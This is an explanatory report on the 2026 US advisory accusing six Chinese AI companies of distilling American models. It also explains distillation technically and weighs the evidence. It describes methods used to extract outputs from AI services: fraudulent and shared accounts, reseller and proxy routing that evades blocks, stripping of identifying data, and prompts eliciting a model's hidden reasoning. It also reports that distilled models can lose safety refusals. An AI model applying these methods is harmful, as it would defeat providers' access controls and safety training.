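# The six Chinese AI companies accused in September 2026 of copying American models

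## The six companies, open-weight models and distillation

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of training their AI models on the outputs of American ones at industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

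Alibaba, the oldest of the six companies, is an e-commerce and cloud-computing conglomerate founded in 1999. AI models are one of its many businesses. Z.AI grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and was long known as Zhipu, a name that some American documents still use. The other four are younger start-ups. MiniMax was founded in 2021, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun were founded in 2023.

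| Company | Chinese name | City | Founded | Founder or parent | Status, September 2026 | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 深度求索 | Hangzhou | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng; owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer | Private | DeepSeek V and R series |
| Moonshot AI | 月之暗面 | Beijing | 2023 | Yang Zhilin | Private | Kimi |
| Alibaba | 阿里巴巴 | Hangzhou | 1999 | Jack Ma and others | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen |
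| MiniMax | 稀宇科技 | Shanghai | 2021 | Yan Junjie and others | Listed in Hong Kong | MiniMax M series |
| StepFun | 阶跃星辰 | Shanghai | 2023 | Jiang Daxin and others | Private | Step |
| Z.AI | 智谱 | Beijing | 2019 | Tang Jie and others, from Tsinghua University | Listed in Hong Kong | GLM |

Z.AI and MiniMax went public in January 2026, according to DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), a Chinese business column about StepFun's plan to do the same. Moonshot AI may follow. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) relayed a market report, on which the company would not comment. Investors used to group these four companies with two other start-ups, Baichuan and 01.AI, as the "six little tigers" of Chinese AI. DoNews notes that Baichuan and 01.AI have since stopped competing in general-purpose models. The other four are all on the American list.

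### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a sequence of tokens (units of text, each about three quarters of an English word) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The function's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts little by little. A model has billions of them, and the largest models have more than a trillion.

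Training usually has three stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the model. At each position, the training program takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that came next, computes the loss $-\log p$, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The resulting model has wide knowledge but does not reliably answer questions, and may well continue a question with another question.

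Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to answer prompts. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the text consists of prompts paired with good answers, and only the answer tokens count towards the loss. The datasets are also far smaller. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter post by one of the developers of the American model Olmo 3, puts that model's SFT set at 20 billion tokens. Distillation is most directly useful at this stage, because a stronger model can write the answers faster and more cheaply than people can.

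In the third stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a task such as a mathematics problem or a programming job. A checker scores the attempts, and the training program makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in the successful ones. Generating the attempts takes up most of the computing used in RL, and another model's text cannot replace them, as Interconnects points out. A stronger model can still help by scoring them.

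### Open weights and open source

A finished model is a file of weights and a fairly short program that runs it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, and customers use those models through an app or an API, a paid interface that lets programs send requests and get replies. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run on their own machines and train further. Its licence sets the conditions of use. DeepSeek released R1, V3 and V4 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and sell copies as long as they keep the copyright notice.

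Open source means more than open weights, although the press often uses the terms interchangeably. Programmers can read source code to understand a program and rebuild it. Weights are closer to a compiled program, which people can run without being able to see what went into making it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source for software, published one for AI in 2024. It requires the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Olmo 3 comes with its data and code. Chinese open-weight models generally come with a technical paper but not the training data. This matters in the present dispute because an outsider cannot simply look up whether a rival's outputs were in the training set.

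Companies have commercial reasons for giving weights away. Few users own the hardware needed to run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so many pay by the token for a hosted copy, often from the company that made it. Developers who only rent a model through an API move to whichever is cheapest, because switching is easy, and DoNews attributes DeepSeek's ability to keep users to its combination of low cost and openness. Releasing weights also builds a young company's reputation and lets outside engineers adapt the model to new uses. Chinese companies can also reach foreign customers who would never send data to a server in China, because those customers can run the model in their own country. In return, the company gives up control of the model. It cannot recall the weights once they are released, and competitors may host the model, modify it or train their own models on its outputs.

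### Distillation with the teacher's probabilities

The agencies use "distillation" broadly to mean training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The technical sense is narrower and goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* describes how to transfer the knowledge of a large, slow network to a small one that can be served to many users with less compute.

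Their starting point was that a good network's wrong answers are informative. Shown a picture of a BMW, an image classifier gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects something it has learned about how things resemble each other. An ordinary label, "BMW", carries none of this. So Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's whole distribution of probabilities. Because the interesting ones are often close to zero, they first flattened the distribution with a temperature $T$. If the network's raw score for option $i$ is $z_i$, its softened probability is

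$$q_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ this is the normal output, and a higher $T$ brings the options closer together. Write $p^{(T)}$ for the teacher's softened probabilities, $q^{(T)}$ for the student's, and $y$ for the correct label. The loss is then a weighted sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\alpha\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\log q_y^{(1)}$$

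The first part rewards agreement with the teacher, and the second rewards the right answer. Softening shrinks the teacher's training signal by a factor of about $T^2$, so multiplying by $T^2$ keeps the balance between the parts roughly the same when the temperature changes. The best results generally came with a much lower weight on the second part.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and consider only three possible next words. The teacher's raw scores are 6 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and 0 for the third word. The student's are 3, 3 and 0.

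| Next word | Teacher, $T=1$ | Teacher, $T=3$ | Student, $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 95.0% | 66.5% | 42.2% |
| Sydney | 4.7% | 24.5% | 42.2% |
| banana | 0.2% | 9.0% | 15.5% |

Before multiplying by $T^2$, the teacher part of the loss is 0.952. The minimum is 0.832, which the student would reach by matching the teacher exactly. The correction to each score is proportional to the gap between the last two columns. Training therefore raises the probability of "Canberra" and lowers the other two, but it stops lowering "Sydney" at 24.5%, well above "banana". The student learns the right answer and also that "Sydney" is a more plausible mistake than "banana".

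The method worked well on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When Hinton and colleagues trained the small network to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected a single number, its built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network assigned to "3" when shown other digits.

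For a language model, the same loss applies at every position in the text, with the whole vocabulary as the list of options. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tested this on machine translation, along with a simpler method. They had the teacher translate the training sentences, kept its best-scoring translation of each, and trained the student on those translations as if they were the correct ones. This worked better than position-by-position matching on English to German and about as well on Thai to English, even though a single translation captures little of the teacher's probability distribution. The teacher's top German-to-English translation held on average only 1.3% of the total probability. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

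### Distillation through an API

The crude version is the one that matters for the accusation, because it needs nothing from the teacher but text. Researchers call distillation "white-box" when the trainer can see the teacher's probabilities or internal workings and "black-box" when only the written replies are visible, a distinction that *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. A paying customer of GPT-5 or Claude is in the black-box position: the parameters, the internal states and the full probabilities all stay out of reach, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, explain. What remains is to collect prompts $x$ with the teacher's replies $y$ and run supervised fine-tuning on them, with the loss

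$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j} \log q\,(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j})$$

where $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the reply, $y_{<j}$ is everything before it, and the training program averages the sum over all the collected pairs.

In the Australian example, the customer sends the question and gets the reply "Canberra". At the ordinary temperature the student gives 48.8% each to Canberra and Sydney and 2.4% to banana, so its loss is $-\log 0.488$, or 0.72. Training raises the probability of Canberra and pushes the other two towards zero, with no sign that Sydney was a better guess than banana. The customer doesn't see the teacher's 4.7% for Sydney, but could recover it roughly by asking a thousand times and counting about 47 replies of "Sydney". Kim and Rush noted more generally that samples from the teacher give an estimate of the full sequence-level loss. API text is thus a small, noisy sample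 of the teacher's probabilities, which the classic method uses directly.

Long replies make up for some of the thinness. If the question is whether 91 is prime, a reply such as "No, because 7 × 13 = 91" gives the student a target at every token, including the factors, so it trains on the method as well as the answer. This is why a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, is valuable. Google showed this reasoning to users of its Gemini models and then quickly hid it. Interconnects gives fear of distillation as the likely reason.

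Claude transcripts alone are not enough to make a copy of Claude, because training a student model to imitate a teacher has known weaknesses. The student sees the teacher's good replies but never its own bad ones. It also learns to continue text written by the teacher, but in use it must continue its own, and early mistakes grow over a long answer. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by pairing each reply from GPT-5-Chat with the untrained student's reply to the same prompt and training the student to prefer the teacher's. Across four small models, this matched or beat the best existing methods in 15 of 16 comparisons. In work on agents that operate websites, *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) separates the teacher's decisions, such as which button to click, from its phrasing and tone, and finds that a small student does significantly worse when it has to learn both at once.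 According to Interconnects, researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse, and getting value from those outputs is a research problem in itself.

### Whose model is the teacher

The training step is the same whoever owns the teacher. What varies is permission.

AI developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic acknowledged in the February 2026 post in which it accused three of the six companies. Since the developer holds the weights, it can use the full probabilities. The results can be very good. Interconnects recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of that to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

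A company may also distil somebody else's open-weight model if the licence allows it. The trainer can again see the probabilities, although matching them token by token is awkward if the two models divide text into tokens differently. The MIT License doesn't prohibit distillation, while Meta's licence for its early Llama models barred users from using the outputs to improve other language models. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot AI distilled contains one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released it for download in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so distilling it appears to be ordinary licensed use.

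The accusation concerns the remaining case, in which a company trains on the outputs of a rival's closed model against the rival's terms of use. American providers have for years forbidden customers to use outputs to build competing models. Academics and small developers in the United States worried about this clause in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded. Interconnects reports no known action against any smaller model builder. NSA, CISA and FBI also accuse the six companies of using resellers to get around limits on where the American services are available. The agencies do not object to distillation itself, which they call "legitimate and useful". Caixin Global reported that Meta advertised its own use of distillation when it released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026.

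Distilling a model through an API does not involve stealing its weights. Someone who stole the weights of Claude or GPT-5 could run that model the same day, with all its abilities and without any training. A company that distils through an API buys or otherwise obtains the model's replies and trains its own model on them. The company's model must already be capable, and it has its own weights and quite possibly a different design and size. It improves mainly on tasks like those the company asked about.

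## The US agencies' case

In the advisory of 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the six companies have taken billions of tokens from American frontier models (the most capable at a given date) since at least late 2024, over millions of exchanges (requests with their replies). The models include versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies say that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, and that it gives them much shorter development times and lower training costs.

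### The argument against the companies

The accusers' argument is partly about money. American developers spend billions of dollars on computing to train a model and try to earn it back from subscriptions and API fees. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, written by an advocate of sanctions, argues that this business model works only while competitors cannot get the same abilities elsewhere. A company that trains a model on Claude's replies and then gives the weights away is competing with Anthropic using a product that Anthropic partly funded.

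The case also concerns export controls on advanced AI chips, which Washington uses to preserve an American lead in computing power. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74% and China's at 14%. Distillation offers Chinese companies a way around part of that disadvantage. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that reinforcement learning is increasingly critical to staying ahead, and that distillation lets a rival extract the abilities it produces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that fast Chinese progress was wrongly taken as proof that export controls had failed, because the progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic also says that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, which gives the company a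 second reason to support the controls.

The accusers' third concern is safety. American developers train their models to refuse help with dangerous tasks such as making biological weapons, but a student model can acquire the abilities without the refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own experiments that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. It also reports that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. Anthropic gives no figures for these experiments, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the effect. On military use, Just Security cites Jamestown Foundation research that found dozens of Chinese army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

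### How the companies allegedly got access

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese developer that wants a large number of Claude's replies therefore has to hide who it is. The agencies allege that some requests went through accounts with false details, and others through premium subscriptions shared by whole teams of developers, which also cost less than paying by the token. Other requests allegedly went through cloud providers or through aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service. Some aggregators automatically strip out information about the user. Grey-market resellers, known in Chinese as "transfer stations", also pass on requests from customers whom the American companies would turn away.

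According to the agencies, the companies spread their traffic over many of these routes at once, and their software switched to another route when a provider blocked one. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory also describes central systems that choose between routes partly by price. This is important to the agencies' case because a few engineers trying out a foreign chatbot would not need a system that manages quotas and costs across several providers, and a company that built one presumably meant to use it for a long time.

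### What kind of document the advisory is

A cybersecurity advisory is a public warning in which agencies describe a threat and recommend defences to the people who run the systems under attack. NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists others from the same summer on ransomware, industrial controllers and Russian phishing. This one is marked TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share it.

The advisory imposes no penalty. The agencies have not charged anyone with a crime, frozen any assets or barred anyone from trading with the six companies, and no court has tested the allegations. The advisory recommends that American AI companies watch for suspicious accounts, share information with each other and alter their replies to suspected copiers, but does not require them to. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* calls it the form that such accusations take shortly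 before talk of sanctions, but that is a prediction.

The agencies describe the companies' behaviour in the vocabulary they use for hostile intrusions, although a breach of a supplier's terms of use would normally be a commercial matter. SecureWorld reports that they classify the behaviour with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and add four tactics missing from the catalogue: getting around subscription and regional limits, routing requests centrally, removing identifying data automatically, and optimising cost.

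The agencies' document is detailed for its type. For most of the companies, it lists the American models they allegedly copied, roughly when, and for what purpose. It does not include request logs, account records or a count of exchanges for each company, and the company entries do not explain how the agencies traced the activity, so readers have to take the attribution on trust. Intelligence agencies routinely withhold such details to protect their sources, so the omission doesn't show that the evidence is weak.

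Some of the advisory's material also overlaps with a post Anthropic published in February. The post described a proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, prompts that got Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and a company that moved its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Going by SecureWorld's summary, all three appear in the advisory in much the same form, and the agencies cite industry disclosures for the proxy networks. The advisory and Anthropic's post should therefore probably be counted as one source on these points. The allegations about GPT, Gemini and Grok, and everything about StepFun, must come from other sources.

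At least one detail cannot be right as printed. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. The error may only reflect careless editing of a longer classified or internal text, but it is still a reason not to rely on any single line of the lists.

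The weakest part of the published case is the claim that distillation was "core", which the agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that a company values the outputs, but much weaker evidence of how good its models would have been without them. Billions of tokens could make up a large part of a fine-tuning set like Olmo 3's, but only a tiny part of the text used in pretraining. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, by the same advocate of sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular company. The agencies answer that question firmly in the advisory, but they have not published the evidence that would settle it.

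### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies write in their summary that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They later write that the Chinese AI sector's general turn to distillation was "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Neither phrase means that Beijing ordered, paid for or organised anything. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% if the agencies were following Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for such words.

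The advisory's title calls the companies only "China-Based", although the agencies could have used stronger language. Other titles in the NSA's list refer to "Chinese Government-linked" and "Russian State-Supported" hackers. SecureWorld finds no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory and treats the claim that Beijing was aware as an inference. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* says the agencies describe a practice that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct. This paraphrase goes a little too far, since a government can know about a practice without encouraging it.

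Members of Congress have made a larger claim than the agencies. In April the House Select Committee on China published the results of an investigation, announced in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). Its report calls the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Five months later the three agencies, which have far better access to intelligence than a committee does, did not repeat the word "directed".

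Anthropic said in February that it had no evidence of direct coordination by the Chinese government, according to Fox News, which saw the company's disclosure first. The statement does not appear in the post that Anthropic published. It also does not rule out coordination, because Anthropic can see only the requests that reach Claude, and these would not normally include an instruction from a ministry to a company in Hangzhou.

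It is plausible that the Chinese government knew, because the resellers operate openly. According to ASIS International, the House committee found sellers of Claude access on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, with 50,000 transactions on the top listings. Chinese officials could hardly have missed a market of that size, and SecureWorld notes that the resellers get around Chinese controls as well as American ones. But officials could have known that people buy access to Claude without knowing that particular AI companies train on its replies. By late April 2026, after public accusations and a formal American message to Beijing, the Chinese government certainly knew of the allegation. The agencies' claim therefore adds information only about the period before then, for which the public evidence is thinnest.

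Some findings in Anthropic's September report are hard to reconcile with close state control. Anthropic describes DeepSeek and Moonshot AI forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude, including police surveillance work and footage from a user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army. A government directing the campaigns would have had strong reason to stop its own security services' data from reaching an American company. The government may have known in general terms about the copying without knowing that these requests were being forwarded.

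### How the accusations developed

As early as 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI began to raise the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The public campaign started on 12 February 2026, when OpenAI sent a memo to the House China committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new, disguised methods to get past its defences. Bloomberg saw the memo, and the Taipei Times (2026) carried its story. On the same day, Google reported attempts to copy Gemini's reasoning in campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts. According to Fox News, Google attributed these to private companies and state-aligned actors.

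Anthropic followed on 23 February with the first detailed disclosure. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By mid-April xAI had made a similar complaint, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the House committee. All four developers whose models appear in the advisory had therefore complained before the executive branch took up the issue.

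On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that this could complicate President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing. Kratsios wrote that the government had its own information about the campaigns, and that it would share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the copiers to account. His claim about the results was narrower than the one the agencies later made. According to ASIS International's summary, the memo said distilled products can seem to match the American ones "on select benchmarks" while costing far less.

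The next day the State Department told its diplomats around the world to raise the matter with foreign governments. Reuters' *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026) quotes the cable, which mentions a separate démarche, or formal diplomatic message, to Beijing. Just Security reports that the diplomats were to warn about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, and the government had not yet publicly added any others.

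The accusations became more specific in July. On 22 July, just after Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model, Kratsios stated in a post that the government had information that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes the post. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions a day earlier (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious, saying on 22 July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Less than seven weeks later, the agencies listed GPT models among the alleged sources for five of the six companies.

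### Six companies in one list, seven in the other

Anthropic's threat report, also published in September, mostly covers hacking, fraud, surveillance and other misuse of Claude, but a chapter near the end covers distillation by seven Chinese companies. Five of them are on the agencies' list: Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.AI. The other two are Xiaomi, which makes phones, cars and the MiMo AI models, and SenseTime, which is best known for facial recognition. StepFun, the sixth company on the agencies' list, is not among the seven.

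| Company | Anthropic, February | State Department cable, April | Advisory, September | Anthropic, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| StepFun | No | No | Yes | No |
| Xiaomi | No | No | No | Yes |
| SenseTime | No | No | No | Yes |

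Neither document explains the difference, but dates may explain some of it. Anthropic's September chapter covers campaigns the company detected after February 2026, while the agencies place StepFun's copying between late 2025 and early 2026. That would explain StepFun's absence from the second report but not from the first. The agencies say StepFun copied several Claude models, so one would expect Anthropic to have noticed something. Anthropic may have seen the traffic but been unable to identify its source, or it may have chosen not to publish. The case against StepFun relies more on the agencies' word than the cases against the other five companies do.

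The absence of Xiaomi and SenseTime from the advisory is easier to explain. The agencies introduce their six names with "including", so the list may not be complete. Xiaomi's campaign was the smallest of those for which Anthropic gives a total, at just over 400,000 exchanges. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude, which doesn't fit the advisory's description of companies breaking into a service they may not use. A company's absence from the advisory is no sign that American officials think it innocent.

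The totals in Anthropic's second report for Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Xiaomi add up to about 190 million exchanges between March and July 2026, compared with 16 million in its first report. Alibaba accounts for roughly four fifths of the 190 million. The totals do not allow a fair ranking of the companies because the periods they cover vary from two weeks to three months. Copying may not have grown twelvefold, because Anthropic also improved its detection between the two reports.

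### How Anthropic links traffic to a company

Anthropic has to establish that a group of accounts is connected, that a particular company is behind them, and that the company trained a model on the replies they received. Its evidence is strongest for the first claim.

In February Anthropic described accounts that sent requests at coordinated times, in identical patterns and with shared payment methods. It also examines the content of requests. Tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability, do not look like normal use. These signs are good evidence of a coordinated operation that collects Claude's replies in bulk, but they do not identify the operator, since any well-organised customer could produce them, including a reseller or a data vendor.

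Anthropic says it identifies the company from matching IP addresses, request metadata, "infrastructure indicators" and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same actors. An IP address is weak evidence by itself when the traffic comes through a reseller, because many customers share the address. ChinaTalk argues that the resellers openly serve Chinese developers in general, and that American accounts of the market are wrong to treat them as something the AI laboratories set up for copying. Lawfare lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among their customers. Anthropic itself found that some of the accounts it ties to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

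Metadata can be much stronger evidence. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that the metadata in Moonshot AI's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It has not said which data it matched. If they were names, email addresses or user names, the match would be hard to dismiss, although it might in principle show only that a few employees were using Claude for their own work. The volume and repetition make that explanation less likely.

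Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic it attributed to MiniMax with MiniMax's public product roadmap. A match in timing is supporting evidence at best, because Chinese AI companies release models so often that some launch will fall near almost any burst of activity. This match counts for more because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released its model, so it did not find the match in hindsight. The traffic's quick move to a newly released Claude model adds little, because many heavy users switch as soon as a better model comes out.

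The September report also cites customers' requests to Kimi or DeepSeek that turned up at Anthropic. Whoever forwarded them must have been handling those customers' traffic, and the most obvious candidate is the company that runs the service. But other firms can host the same open-weight models, so Anthropic would also need to rule out an intermediary. It says that it attributes the campaigns with high confidence but does not show how it ruled one out.

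It is hardest to prove from outside that a company trained on the replies, because training happens on the company's own machines. Anthropic reports, however, that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Z.AI used Claude to clean up reasoning text for training. Requests like these would show what the replies were for, which makes them better evidence than any amount of traffic, but they would not show how much the finished model gained. Klein told Fox News in February that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that Anthropic could not measure them precisely.

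The public can check very little of this. For a network of fake dating apps in the same September report, Anthropic publishes web domains, a network address and the names of app packages, which other investigators can look up. It publishes nothing comparable for the seven AI companies. It says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, so some outsiders have probably seen more. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter chip controls. The central question is who sent the requests, and the public has little evidence of that besides the word of Anthropic and the three agencies.

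## The answer from Beijing, the companies and sceptics

The Chinese government answered the advisory within a day. On 9 September Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told reporters in Beijing that the United States should "refrain from making unfounded accusations and smearing China", as quoted in China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). She credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, and said the two countries should work together more. She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

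Liu Chang, spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* (2026) quoted the emailed statement on 9 September.

The Commerce Ministry gave the fullest reply, on the same day. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) translates its central phrase as "groundless and legally unsound", while *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, has "groundless and without legal basis". The Chinese phrase, 于事无凭，于法无据, is closer to "without proof in fact, without basis in law". The ministry thus disputed the proof but never said outright that the six companies had not trained on American models' outputs. In the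 full text, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it also objected to American threats against Chinese companies "over their distillation activities". It seems to assume that they distil something, though not necessarily American models. The ministry offered talks with Washington and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against the companies.

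The ministry had said much the same on 27 July, after American officials accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude to build Kimi K3. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a translation of that statement, titled *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. According to the centre's introduction, the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The two positions are compatible, but the second does not support the first.

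None of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, wrote on 10 September that neither the Foreign Ministry nor, as far as anyone publicly knew, any of the companies had rebutted the specific allegations. EconoTimes's summary of the dispute on 26 October quoted only one Chinese reply, the Commerce Ministry's. This suggests the companies stayed quiet into the autumn, although a short news item could have missed a statement.

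The companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt. A company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to say little, and the government had already spoken for the whole industry. Still, the companies were best placed to deny the allegations, because they know what is in their training sets and the ministries presumably don't.

### Distillation as common practice

The Commerce Ministry mainly argues that distillation is a neutral technique that model developers use worldwide, including in the United States. It says the technique helps models learn efficiently and spreads the benefits of AI to developing countries. It also says American officials have relabelled distillation as an attack because they are anxious about competition. The ministry accuses them of a double standard, saying that Chinese companies offer their open models to everyone and that American companies' own research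 reports disclose "extensive distillation of Chinese models". It did not name these companies or reports.

The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, so the disagreement is about permission. DeepSeek permits distillation under its MIT License, while Anthropic and OpenAI do not let competitors distill their models. The charge of a double standard would be stronger if Washington tolerated American companies that distilled a rival's closed model through false accounts. The charge has some force against how the American developers enforce their own terms, since there is no known case of them using the same clause against smaller model builders.

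The ministry's better argument is that some American AI companies abuse their market position by imposing unfair conditions on users, "such as broad geographic restrictions". It also suspects that the agencies issued the advisory partly to endorse those conditions. Its term for them, 霸王条款 (literally "overlord clauses"), is everyday Chinese for one-sided contracts that a powerful seller forces on customers. On this view, a Chinese developer who reaches Claude through a reseller is getting around a restriction that should not exist.

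The ban on building competing models from the outputs applies to customers in California as much as to those in Beijing. Many people outside China might find it odd that a company can refuse to serve a whole country and then call on the security services when someone there gains access. That objection to the geographic rule does not excuse breaking the ban on competing models or giving false details to open an account. It also gives no reason to doubt that the traffic took place.

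### The companies' own research

Chinese officials also say that the companies' success comes from their own work. In its July statement, published in English as *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement*, the Commerce Ministry said that Chinese AI companies had long done basic research and that some of their models already led in certain capabilities, such as front-end coding (programming what users see on a website). Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several independent researchers similarly drew attention to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

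The companies publish many of their methods, and outsiders use some of them. In 2024, for example, DeepSeek described a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program rewards each attempt according to how far it beats the group's average. Free training software now includes the method, and American developers use it.

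This is good evidence that the companies have capable researchers, and it makes it hard to believe that they only copy. It is much weaker evidence about how any particular model was trained. A reinforcement learning method works whether or not the model was first fine-tuned on Claude's replies, so an outsider who reproduces the method learns nothing about where DeepSeek or Moonshot AI got their training data. To rule out copying, someone would have to rebuild the model from its original data, which the companies generally do not release.

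Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposite view on the day the advisory came out. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he told an audience in Dallas, according to Associated Press (2026). If the ministry is right about front-end coding, his claim is too simple. A model that is better at a task than all the models it could have copied must have learned part of that task in another way, such as reinforcement learning on its own attempts, though it may still have started from their answers.

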